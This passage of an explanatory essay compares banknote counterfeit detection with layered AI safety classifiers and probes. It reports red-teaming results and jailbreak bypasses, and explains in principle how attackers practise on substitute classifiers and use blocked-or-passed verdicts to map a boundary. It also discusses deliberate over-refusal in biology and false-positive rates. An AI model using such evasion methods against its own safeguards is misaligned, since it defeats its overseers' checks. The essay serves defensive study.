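| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 | Computing cost (original pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 |
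| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three newer designs, a rate 57% below that of the original pair. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, so the newer designs are probably more robust, but the counts are too small to rank them against one another. The team also changed the bounties and half of the questions partway through testing.

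No universal jailbreak was found for the final system in a bounty programme, but the Shakespeare hologram is a reason to be cautious about that result. The two-stage cascade had the same result in the same kind of programme, where no single attack got it to answer all eight questions in full detail. Yet according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

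### What a row of ready-made filters catches

Anthropic designed its layers to work together. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead tested six filters from different sources, including OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's LlamaGuard and PromptGuard, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They applied ten published jailbreak techniques to 417 harmful requests and ran the results through the filters. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. Many jailbreaks reported as successful in research papers would therefore fail against a model with a suitable filter in front of it.

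The filters sometimes complemented each other. With Mistral-7B as the target, one technique got every prompt past the GradSafe filter and 97% of them past OpenAI's input check. Another filter, InjecGuard, caught all of them, although it caught fewer than half of plainly worded harmful requests. A weak filter can still be a useful second layer if it catches what the others miss, much as a crude check of a banknote by touch is useful in the dark.

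But "at least one filter" is a generous standard. PromptGuard, one of the two most effective filters in the study, also flagged every harmless request in a test set on the same topics, so its flags did not help separate attacks from ordinary questions. The other, o3, flagged 14% of the harmless requests. A developer who blocked everything that any of the six filters flagged would have an unusable product. Most of the attacks also predated the study and had targeted the model without a filter. Attackers who knew about the filters would have had reason to change their methods.

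### Whether classifiers differ as much as ink and paper

Measurements in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) suggest that two classifiers can have much more in common than two features on a note. The test items included 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two language models from Anthropic, acting as judges, each missed 10.5% of these actions, close to the 10% miss rate in the invented example. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did.

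Yang also tested a list of 174 fixed text patterns. The list missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, more than either judge did. But the list and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Simple pattern matching and a language model evidently make different mistakes.

Yang puts such results on one scale by calculating how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate. The formula divides the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added only about a third of a layer. Judges from different companies gave no clear advantage over judges from the same one. The pattern list and the judge together were equivalent to about two independent layers.

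Testing each layer alone can mislead. Adding new patterns for cloud computing to the list cut the list's miss rate by a fifth, but did not improve a system that already had three judges, because the judges were already catching those cases. A buyer with such a system who chose by published accuracy figures would have paid for an upgrade that had no effect.

Yang's figures come from a fixed collection of actions, and nobody was trying to evade the checks. The default pattern list missed 53% of a separate set of cases about cloud services and similar systems, which it did not cover. An attacker who knew the patterns could also write actions that avoid them. The results therefore support mixing different kinds of check, but they do not show that a pattern list would hold up against a determined opponent.

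Software engineers encountered the problem of shared mistakes long before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson on programs that different people wrote independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues recently found the same pattern in code from twelve AI models across 224 problems. A majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

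#### Shared data and hard cases

Two classifiers might fail on the same item because they learned the same mistaken pattern, or because the item is hard for any classifier. Training them on different data should help with the first problem but may not help with the second.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of classifiers learning the wrong lesson from their training data. In two widely used training sets, one superficial feature of an answer almost always went with the label "harmless", even though it does not make an answer safe. The team added this feature to harmful answers without changing their harmful content. Three classifiers trained on these sets then changed their output to "harmless" for 16% to 38% of the harmful answers. For two classifiers trained on a differently built set, the figure was about 5%, hardly more than when the team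 added irrelevant text.

A developer who stacked the first three classifiers would have three layers with the same flaw, like three cashiers who had learned from the same faulty leaflet, rather than separate checks like ink and paper. The flaw can at least be repaired once someone finds it. Feng and colleagues cut the average failure rate of seven affected classifiers from 16.4% to 3.4% by suppressing a small number of internal components, with little loss of ordinary accuracy and no retraining.

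When safeguards fail on the same requests, it is difficult to tell whether they share a weakness or the requests are just hard to block. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used automated jailbreak searches to attack seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but two runs of the same attack on the model without safeguards overlapped about as much in the requests they succeeded on. For pairs that excluded the strongest safeguard, most of the overlap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how readily the unguarded model answered each request. Much of the apparent similarity between safeguards therefore came from the model behind them.

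On a model with stronger refusal training, the same adjustment explained only about a third of the overlap. Yang's estimates for judges of agent actions range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. Hard cases clearly contribute to the shared failure, but nobody yet knows how much of it would remain if developers varied their data and methods as widely as possible.

#### Different ways of reading the same conversation

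Probes are the best candidate so far for a different kind of layer. Sharma and colleagues trained the probe and the separate classifiers on the same distribution of examples, yet on jailbreak attempts the classifiers' scores agreed less with the probe's than with each other's. Combining the probe with a classifier also caught more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and used less compute. This suggests that a new source of evidence can partly make up for similar training data.

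Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared probes with language models given written instructions, testing how well each detected requests for help with cyberattacks. No method was best on every kind of input. The chosen probe missed 2% of requests disguised with well-known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9%. On newly written disguises, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

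The team combined the probe and the language model in a cascade. If the probe's score is very high or very low, it determines the result. The cases in between, about 8% of the total, go to the language model. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Google now uses probes on live Gemini traffic. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

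Researchers disagree about how hard it is to deceive a probe. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal activations. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment suggests otherwise. On ordinary prompts, their probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time. But it blocked only 30 of 800 prompts from automated attacks, which had searched for wording that the probe scored as harmless. However, their attacker could check each draft against the probe, which read only one layer of a small model. Anthropic's probe reads every layer, and its red-teamers could not see the scores. The two results are therefore compatible, but Anthropic's may depend on keeping the scores hidden.

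### Testing the layers together

If layers interact, a developer cannot work out the strength of the whole system from tests of its parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed showed this by removing the strongest of seven safeguards (a separate classifier) and attacking the other six together. Tests of each of the six alone had implied that attacks would succeed on 47% of requests, but the actual figure was 57%. Attacks on the best of the six alone succeeded on 65%, so stacking gave less than half of the expected benefit.

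With all seven layers in place, attacks succeeded on 2% of requests, compared with 3% with the classifier alone. The other six layers added little protection and many false alarms, and the full system rejected 83% of harmless test prompts. When the researchers switched to another kind of automated attack, with about a thirtieth as many attempts, the classifier's miss rate rose from 3% to 19%. Testing with only the first attack would have made the classifier seem almost sufficient by itself.

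Some failures bypass every classifier at once because they occur outside the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. If a configuration error routes a conversation around the classifiers, their accuracy doesn't matter. Similarly, the quality of Portuguese banknotes was no protection against Reis, because he went to the printer. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing the deployed system from end to end as well as its individual models.

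McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that attacks aimed at each layer in turn can succeed where ordinary ones fail. They advise developers to make every refusal look the same and take the same time, so that an attacker cannot tell which layer responded. Developers should also keep the models they use as filters separate from any that the public can use, since an attacker could otherwise practise on a copy. They should test the complete system against attacks designed to get through several layers, because passing a test with ordinary jailbreaks may only mean that nobody has yet targeted the whole system.

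## Setting the threshold when nearly everything checked is legitimate

Every layer of a defence needs a threshold, the amount of evidence at which it rejects an item. A lower threshold catches more bad items but also rejects more good ones. The best threshold depends partly on how common bad items are, and counterfeits are very rare in today's major currencies.

### How many notes are false

The European Central Bank's press release *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 14 counterfeits per million genuine notes, one of the lowest since the euro's launch. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* puts the British rate for 2025 at just under 41 per million. The Bank of Canada's *Currency* reports 9 per million in 2024, against a target of 30.

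| Currency | Official rate per million notes | Counterfeits found in 2024 | Counterfeits found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | 14 (2025) | about 555,000 | 444,000 |
| Bank of England notes | under 41 (2025) | 99,000 | 200,000 |
| Canadian dollar | 9 (2024) | 22,478 | 42,204 |

These rates can change quickly. The British count doubled in a year, almost entirely because of false £20 notes, but it was still far below the 747,000 that the Bank of England's *Banknote statistics* shows for 2012. Canada's count of counterfeit notes that criminals successfully passed, from the national police's (RCMP) *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*, also nearly doubled. If the official Canadian rate rose in proportion, it reached about 17 per million in 2025.

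A rate per million notes is only a rough guide to what a cashier meets. *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting*, an article in the trade newsletter Currency News, objects that the calculation includes every note in circulation, and proposes one based on the notes people use in transactions. De Heij's *Banknote design for retailers and public* (2010), a study for the Dutch central bank, cites an estimate that people were hoarding about two-thirds of the value of all euro notes. If two-thirds of the notes lay idle today, the rate among the rest would be about 42 per million instead of 14. But counterfeits make up a smaller share of checks than of notes, because a genuine note passes through many tills, whereas a counterfeit often leaves circulation after a single use.

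Either way, few people ever knowingly receive a counterfeit. De Heij estimates that a retailer receives about 120 notes a day and a private person one or two. At 14 counterfeits per million notes, a shop open 300 days a year would receive one about every two years, and a private person about every 130 years.

### The base-rate calculation

When counterfeits are rare, most of the notes flagged by even a very good detector can be genuine. If a currency has 15 counterfeits per million notes, a machine that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine notes will flag an average of 14.85 counterfeits and about 1,000 genuine notes in every million, so only about 1.5% of the notes it flags are counterfeit.

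In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of bad items the detector catches and *f* the share of good items it flags, the share of flags that are correct is *bh* / (*bh* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When bad items are rare, this share depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change it. For half its flags to be correct, the machine would have to cut its false positives from 1,000 per million to about 15.

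An easier way is to check the flagged notes a second time. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms 14.7 of the counterfeits and wrongly confirms one genuine note, so about 94% of the notes flagged twice are counterfeit. But the second check can also miss counterfeits, which roughly doubles the share missed, from 1% to 2%. Because it examines only about one note in a thousand, the second check can be slow and expensive.

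The threshold should also reflect what each kind of mistake costs. Decision theory expresses the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, the number of times more likely the evidence would be if the note were false than if it were genuine. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a checker should reject a note when this ratio exceeds

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative).

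At 15 counterfeits per million, there are about 67,000 genuine notes for every counterfeit. If accepting a false £20 note costs a shop £20 and wrongly refusing a good one costs it £1 in lost time and goodwill, the cashier should refuse a note only when the evidence is more than about 3,300 times (67,000 ÷ 20) as likely with a counterfeit as with a genuine note. A slightly odd appearance is much weaker evidence than that.

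### How well people detect counterfeits

In experiments, untrained people fall far short of that standard. In *Strategic Eye Movements are Used to Support Object Authentication*, 26 British adults looked at 35 five-pound notes, two of them counterfeit, and judged each as quickly as possible without touching it. They rejected 65.4% of the counterfeits and 14.5% of the genuine notes. Three participants accepted both counterfeits.

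A cashier who behaved like this at a real till would refuse about 17 good notes a day. With 15 counterfeits per million notes, only about one refusal in 15,000 would be correct. No shop could work this way, so cashiers have to demand much stronger evidence before refusing a note, and they miss more counterfeits as a result.

Psychologists use a measure called *d′* (d-prime) to separate a person's ability from their threshold. It converts the catch rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a normal curve and takes the distance between them, so guessing gives a score of zero. The British participants averaged 1.79. Under the usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width, a person with that score who refused only one genuine note in 1,000 would catch about 10% of counterfeits. If they handled 120 notes a day, they would still wrongly refuse one about every eight days.

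The Dutch central bank tested people on real counterfeits that had already deceived someone. In *Finding counterfeited banknotes*, Van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2020) first showed 63 members of the public and 14 central-bank counterfeit experts images of 20 counterfeit and 40 genuine euro notes, for half a second, one second or up to ten seconds. The researchers counted a *d′* of 1.25 as decent performance. A person who errs equally often in both directions reaches it by catching 73% of counterfeits and wrongly rejecting 27% of genuine notes. The public did better than chance but fell short of this level, while the experts did reasonably well even with half a second.

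In a second experiment, participants handled real notes. They did better when they could both see and touch a note, especially with more time. Sight helped most at first glance, and touch helped more the longer they held the note.

Tests for the Bank of Canada, described by van der Horst and colleagues, had found a similar benefit from combining sight and touch. Members of the public, shop cashiers and bank tellers had up to seven seconds to examine each note. They detected 87% of the counterfeits by sight alone, with the notes in plastic sleeves, 74% by touch alone, with the notes behind a screen, and 92% using both senses. These figures are much higher than the British ones, but the studies used different notes and time limits, and a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

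### Why cashiers skip the check

All these participants knew they were looking for counterfeits. A cashier's main task is to read the note's value and give change. An internal Dutch study found that most cashiers accept or refuse a note within three seconds, without using a device. In a Dutch survey, 70% of respondents said they had not deliberately checked a note in the previous five years.

Many people would not know what to check. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (Van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2021) cites survey results showing that 69% of the Dutch public knew that euro notes have a watermark, but only 6% knew what it depicts. Checking a note closely can also be embarrassing, because it suggests that the customer is a criminal. De Heij says a retailer's check should take less than two seconds and avoid any discussion with the customer.

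Even people who look for counterfeits are more likely to miss them when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert, observers who searched images for a target missed it more than four times as often when it appeared in 1% of images as when it appeared in half of them. Counterfeits are hundreds of times rarer than the targets that appeared in 1% of images.

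The 2021 Dutch study tested whether expectations alone affect detection. In it, 422 people saw euro notes for one second each and judged whether they were genuine. Each false note had one counterfeit feature, either the hologram or the shiny green number. Before each round, the researchers told them that a third, half or two-thirds of the notes would be counterfeit, although the true share was always half. People detected more counterfeits when they expected more. They also did better when a pink frame surrounded the false feature than when it surrounded a genuine one. Overall performance was poor, but 66 students with unlimited viewing time did better and showed the same two effects.

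If nearly everything an AI classifier flags is a false alarm, the people who review the flags will learn to expect false alarms and will probably miss more of the real attacks. The developer could mix known attacks into the review queue, which would keep reviewers alert and measure how many attacks they miss.

### What a cash machine does with a doubtful note

Machines, which don't get bored or embarrassed, now find most counterfeits. The Bank of England says the cash industry finds the vast majority when it sorts notes for authenticity and wear. The public, shops and police searches account for a smaller number.

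Banks in the euro area may reissue notes that customers have deposited, but Decision ECB/2010/14 of the European Central Bank requires them to check the notes first. If they use a machine, its type must have passed a test on real counterfeits at one of the national central banks. A pass is valid for a year, and only as long as the machine can still detect every counterfeit known to the Eurosystem (the European Central Bank and the national central banks of the euro countries). A machine that passed last year may fail this year because forgers have improved.

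For machines that customers operate themselves, such as those that accept deposits, the rules provide five outcomes instead of a simple yes or no:

| Machine's finding | What happens to the note | Customer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected: not recognised as a euro note | The machine returns it | No credit |
| Suspect: a security feature is missing or clearly out of tolerance | The bank sends it, with the customer's details, to the national authorities within 20 working days | No credit |
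| Not clearly authenticated: recognised, but the machine cannot confirm every feature | The bank sends it to the national central bank within 20 working days | The bank may give credit |
| Genuine and fit | The bank may reissue it | Credit |
| Genuine but unfit | It goes to the national central bank | Credit |

Banks respond more severely when the evidence of forgery is stronger. A missing security feature is good evidence, so the bank refuses to credit the customer and gives their name to the authorities. A weak signal usually means that the note is worn. The bank still does not reissue the note, but it may credit the customer before the note is examined, so an honest customer need not lose money because of a false positive. The bank can therefore set a low threshold for holding notes for examination and a much higher one for treating a customer as a suspect.

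Removing unfit notes also helps detection. Handling flattens raised ink and softens paper, and wrinkles add what De Heij calls a "tactile noise level". Worn notes vary more, so a checker must either tolerate larger deviations from the design or reject more genuine notes. Issuers reduce this variation by destroying worn notes. The Bank of England destroyed £917 million worth in the year to early 2025. An AI developer has no similar way to make legitimate requests more alike.

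### Forgeries made for the ultraviolet lamp

A machine check can catch flaws only in the properties it measures, and forgers find out what those are. De Heij reports an example from the Dutch central bank's work. Many shops checked euro notes under an ultraviolet lamp, which makes certain inks glow, and counterfeiters began to target these shops with notes whose glowing features looked similar to the genuine ones or even better. A shopkeeper who relied on the lamp would have found such a note convincing even if its paper or watermark was wrong. De Heij concluded that central banks should replace the ultraviolet features meant for retailers and that shops needed more reliable automatic devices.

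Similarly, an old Bank of Canada leaflet for retailers calls it a myth that an ultraviolet light is enough to check a note. Detection machines often verify only one feature, so the leaflet advises checking two or three.

Forgers don't need to imitate security features if nobody checks them. According to the Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly*, some of the counterfeits found in Germany in 2025 imitated no security features and had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them. These used to be mostly €10 and €20 notes, but a growing number are now €50 notes. The prop notes got through because people did not look, whereas the lamp missed forgeries because it measured too little.

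A safety classifier can fail in the same way as the lamp. Some of the classifiers described earlier treated a superficial feature of an answer as a sign of harmlessness, and attackers could easily copy that feature. Testing these classifiers on ordinary cases would not have exposed the problem, just as testing the lamp on older counterfeits would not have shown that it was unreliable.

### How often classifiers flag ordinary users

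The base rate of dangerous requests is unknown, though presumably low for the worst kinds. A developer can still work out a limit on the share of its classifier's flags that are correct, which is the base rate divided by the fraction of all requests the classifier flags. Even a classifier that catches every attack cannot exceed that limit.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 per million, for Constitutional Classifiers++, the layered system that starts with a probe. The rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic but did not act on the scores. Sharma and colleagues had reported 0.38% for the previous generation. If 15 exchanges per million were real attempts to get help with a weapon, the same rate as counterfeits in the worked example, at most 3% of the new system's flags would be right, compared with at most 0.4% of the old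 system's, so most of the people flagged would still be innocent.

A single flag is poor grounds for banning anyone. If the classifier randomly flagged 0.05% of exchanges, an innocent person with 1,000 exchanges would have a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse, but less so if the person is a chemist whose ordinary work keeps setting off the classifier.

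False positives do cluster in this way, and an average over all traffic hides it. If 1% of traffic concerned chemistry and biology and all the flags fell there, the same overall rate of 0.05% would mean flagging 5% of exchanges in those fields. A toxicologist might have exchanges flagged every day, even though people who use the model to write letters would never notice the classifier.

False-positive rates are hard to compare across developers because they depend on which requests are sampled. In Xin and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 flagged 14% of harmless requests, all on the same topics as the attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate of 1.5% amounts to a false-positive rate of nearly 99% for a tester with permission to use advanced attack techniques. Neither number conflicts with Anthropic's 0.05%, because each comes from a different sample of requests. Users would learn more from separate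 rates for everyday traffic and for legitimate professional work in each sensitive field.

### The safety margin in Fable 5

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a range of requests that are probably harmless, so that only those that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this range a safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than for any earlier model and said it expected users to find this frustrating.

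A developer might tolerate far more mistaken refusals than a shop would, because a missed forgery loses the shop £20, while a missed attack could be catastrophic. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one request in a million came from someone preparing such an attack, and that missing it did a million times as much harm as refusing an honest user. The two factors would cancel in the formula for the threshold, so the developer should block a request as soon as the evidence favours harm at all, even though nearly every block would be a mistake. But nobody can measure the harm of a catastrophe that has not happened, and the formula cannot correct for an overestimate, which would lead the developer to refuse far too many people.

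The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that shifts the boundary only slightly will unlock requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous, and leave the seriously harmful ones blocked. Anthropic puts the first widely discussed bypass of Fable 5 in this class. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all of them could write the demonstration. The bypass therefore gave an attacker little or no uplift.

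Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which inconveniences programmers who had nothing to do with the incident. If Anthropic's assessment of the bypass was right, the security benefit was small. But the US government had restricted the model because of the incident, so Anthropic also had to satisfy a regulator.

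### Fallback to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model. The user still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one. The fallback model was Opus 4.8 in June, and by August biology questions went to Opus 5.

Falling back to a weaker model resembles the way a bank treats a note that its machine cannot clearly authenticate. The bank may credit the customer but keeps the note out of circulation. Similarly, Anthropic helps the user but withholds the capability that worries it. Fallback also lowers the best threshold for intervening. If an answer from the weaker model harms an honest user a tenth as much as a refusal would, the developer can justify intervening on a tenth of the evidence. The method depends on a real gap in ability between the two models. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 cannot give a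 malicious user as much help with biology as Fable 5 can, but the developer has to check this again each time the fallback model improves.

When a bank's machine flags a note as doubtful, an expert establishes within weeks whether it is genuine, so the bank can correct any mistake and learn how often the machine is wrong. Fallback doesn't give AI developers this advantage, because a developer who reroutes a question about a virus usually never finds out why the person asked.

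### Who pays for the mistakes

A shop loses the value of any forgery it accepts and the goodwill of any customer it wrongly refuses, so it has reason to weigh the two kinds of error against each other. With a safety classifier, the two kinds of error harm different people. False positives harm users, while false negatives would harm the victims of an attack, who may never have used the model. The developer sets the threshold but is affected by both only indirectly, through lost customers, damage to its reputation or the response of governments.

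Anthropic has explained why it put so much of the burden on biology users. When it launched Fable 5, it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and its classifier could not yet distinguish such work from ordinary biology precisely enough. It blocked almost all biology so that people in other fields could use the model at once, rather than make everyone wait weeks or months for the classifier to improve. This mainly helped programmers, writers and others who never asked about biology, while students and doctors got a weaker model for their biology questions.

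The August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, which restored much of what these users had lost. A developer can always achieve such a cut by raising the threshold, but then more harmful requests get through. It is better to make the classifier more accurate at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, which corresponds to a higher *d′*. Anthropic describes the update as this kind of improvement and says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests. The announcement includes a figure for the drop in fallbacks but none for missed harmful requests, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from a higher threshold.

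## Secret checks, public checks and what a verdict gives away

People can only check a banknote for features they know about, but forgers know about those features too and copy them. Central banks therefore put both public and secret features on the same note.

Public security features let anyone recognise a fake and refuse it. The Bank of Finland's *Recognition of banknotes* teaches people to feel a euro note, tilt it and hold it against the light, and lists what they should find. Forgers can use the same list to learn what to imitate. Issuers accept this risk because a shopkeeper can avoid losing money on a fake only by refusing it at the till.

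Secret features expose forgeries that copy every public feature. These notes may pass in shops, but many eventually reach a central bank's sorting machines, which also check the secret features. According to the news site EUbusiness, only the European Central Bank and a few manufacturers know some of the euro's features. A secret check comes too late to protect the shopkeeper who accepted the note, but it keeps the note from returning to circulation and alerts the bank to a new kind of forgery.

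Some issuers do without secret features. In *Do You Need a Level 3 Security Feature?*, Strickland writes that public and machine features are sometimes enough, and that an issuer with little risk of a sophisticated attack may decide against the third, secret level. Strickland heads product marketing at the banknote printer De La Rue, which presumably has a commercial interest in selling all three levels.

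AI developers have less reason than central banks to publish their checks, because the public doesn't have to run a safety classifier. A developer can keep the classifier on its own servers, much as a central bank keeps its best sensors in its own building. But honest users need to know what the classifier blocks and when it has blocked them, so that they can rephrase a request, complain or use another tool.

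### The life cycle of a secret feature

Banknote designers assume that forgers will discover a note's secret features, and they plan for it. Anderson's *Security Printing and Seals* sets out the theory. The designer gives a note perhaps twenty features that the issuer does not advertise. The issuer tells bank staff and other trained inspectors about some of them, and forgers eventually learn about those too. The issuer then reveals more to the inspectors. Once forgers know all the features, the issuer replaces the note.

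A bank teller cannot check a feature that only the laboratory knows about, so the issuer has to reveal its secret features before anyone outside the laboratory can use them. If it revealed two at a time and forgers took three years to learn to copy each pair, twenty features would last 30 years.

Machines can use up the supply of secrets much faster. Bank tellers leak secrets one at a time and often inaccurately, but Anderson points out that a thief who steals a vending machine, takes it apart and reads out its software has a complete and accurate description of its checks. Reading the first machine may take weeks or months, but if the central bank then gives manufacturers a new secret to look for, the thief can steal another machine and have that secret within days. In the invented example, reading a machine that checked ten unrevealed features would use up 15 of the issuer's 30 years at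 once.

A stolen classifier would be at least as useful to an attacker, who could test any number of prompts on it without the developer noticing. Developers accept this risk from the start when they publish a classifier for download, as with HaloGuard 1.0. Most classifiers also lack a reserve of unused checks, because developers train one model on everything they know and deploy it all at once. A developer could create a reserve by using some detectors only to review old conversations. Attackers would find these detectors hard to study because they would get no immediate verdict from them.

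### Europium in euro notes

An issuer also has to hand out its product, so anyone can examine it. Euro notes glow in several colours under ultraviolet light. *Countering Counterfeits with Chemistry*, in the student newspaper The Bubble, reports that the exact chemicals are officially secret. Chemists still know of at least one element in them, europium. Brunning (2019), in *Europium*, an information sheet for the Royal Society of Chemistry, says that its fluorescent compounds protect euro notes against forgery.

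The identification relies on standard laboratory methods. The fluorescing atoms absorb ultraviolet light and release the energy as visible light. An instrument called a spectrometer separates this light by wavelength, and the pattern helps to show which element is responsible. An article in the magazine Spectroscopy describes using a commercial spectrometer to examine the glow of the European Union flag on a €20 note.

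This discovery probably did little damage. The glow was never secret, and forgers had already learned to imitate it well enough to pass under a shop's lamp. Knowing the element helps a forger only against a sensor that measures the spectrum, and the forger would still need the right compound in the right ink. Limited access to europium seems a weak safeguard, though The Bubble's article argues that counterfeiters are unlikely to have access to such elements. Brunning lists low-energy light bulbs and phone screens among the products that contain it. The case shows that an issuer cannot rely for long on keeping a note's ingredients secret from anyone with a laboratory.

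### What the key of a classifier would be

Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy will learn how a system works. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know a cipher's design, which is slow to replace, but only a few hold the key, which is short and can be changed quickly.

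A secret chemical in a banknote fails this test, because the bank can change it only by printing new notes. The Sandia proposal to sign each sheet's fibre pattern comes much closer to passing, because forgers could know the whole scheme and still lack the secret key.

It is hard to say which part of a classifier would be its key. The candidates are the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the blocking threshold. The policy is ruled out because Anthropic publishes the categories of cybersecurity requests it blocks, and the general training method is also public. The weights are somewhat like a key because a company can keep the file secret, but they behave differently from a key in use.

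Cryptographers choose a key at random, so knowing one key reveals nothing about another. But two classifiers trained to recognise the same dangers will make many of the same mistakes, even if their weights have nothing visibly in common. An attacker can therefore practise on a substitute classifier. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on one part of a defence. An attack prepared on a substitute with the same purpose but different written instructions also worked on the original.

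A good key also stays secret while its owner uses it, whereas every verdict from a classifier reveals a little about its decision boundary. Replacing the weights is also slow, as Anthropic's weeks of work on its biology classifier showed. Keeping the weights secret is still worthwhile, because it forces attackers to use a substitute or experiment on the live system, where the developer can watch them. But a classifier has no small secret that would keep it safe if attackers knew everything else.

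### How yes-or-no answers leak

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a secret if the attacker can ask often enough. Suppose a banknote has 20 hidden features, each either present or absent, and a machine accepts only the correct combination. A forger who guesses blindly may need as many as 2²⁰ (1,048,576) tries, and about half that on average.

Now suppose the forger has a genuine note whose hidden features he can alter but not see. He sets the first feature to "present" and puts the note in the machine. The machine accepts the note if genuine notes have that feature and rejects it if they don't, so he learns the correct setting either way. He restores that setting and moves on to the next feature. After 20 tests, he knows the whole combination.

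With *n* features, this forger needs *n* tests instead of up to 2ⁿ. Going from 20 features to 40 would raise the maximum number of blind guesses to more than a trillion, but he would need only 20 more tests.

The difference comes from how much the forger learns from each answer. He needs to learn 20 bits, and a yes-or-no answer gives him at most one, and only when both answers are equally likely. That is the case when he starts from a note that passes and changes one feature, so he learns a full bit each time. A blind guess passes only about once in a million tries, so he learns about 0.00002 bits per guess on average.

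Real notes don't have 20 independent switches, and a classifier weighs all the words of a request together, so an attacker couldn't work out either one this easily. But like the forger, someone attacking a classifier can have a starting point that passes, a clear answer to each attempt and unlimited retries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI when the only feedback was whether each input was blocked.

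### Quantum money

Physicists have studied the same leak in an imaginary currency that nobody could copy even with perfect equipment. Around 1970 Stephen Wiesner proposed banknotes that each carry a serial number and a row of *n* qubits. A qubit is the smallest unit of quantum information, such as the state of a single particle. The bank puts each qubit into one of four states and records its choices. Two of the states can be read with one type of measurement, and the other two with a second type. The matching measurement reads the qubit without changing it, while the wrong one gives a random answer and destroys the original state.

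The bank knows which measurement to use on each qubit, but a forger does not. *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces* (Aaronson and Christiano, 2012) explains that a forger's chance of copying a note of n qubits is at most (3/4)ⁿ, which is about three in ten trillion for 100 qubits.

This limit assumes that the forger never uses the bank's checking service. *An online attack against Wiesner's quantum money* (Lutomirski, 2010) describes a quantum version of the 20-test calculation, which works if the bank returns every note it tests, including those it rejects. The forger applies an operation to the first qubit that swaps two of the four possible states and leaves the other two unchanged, then sends the note to the bank. If the note passes, the qubit was in one of the unchanged states. If it fails, the qubit was in one of the swapped states, and he reverses the operation. Either way, he now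 knows which measurement will read the qubit without disturbing it. He repeats this for each qubit, and after *n* tests he knows the whole note and can make as many copies as he likes.

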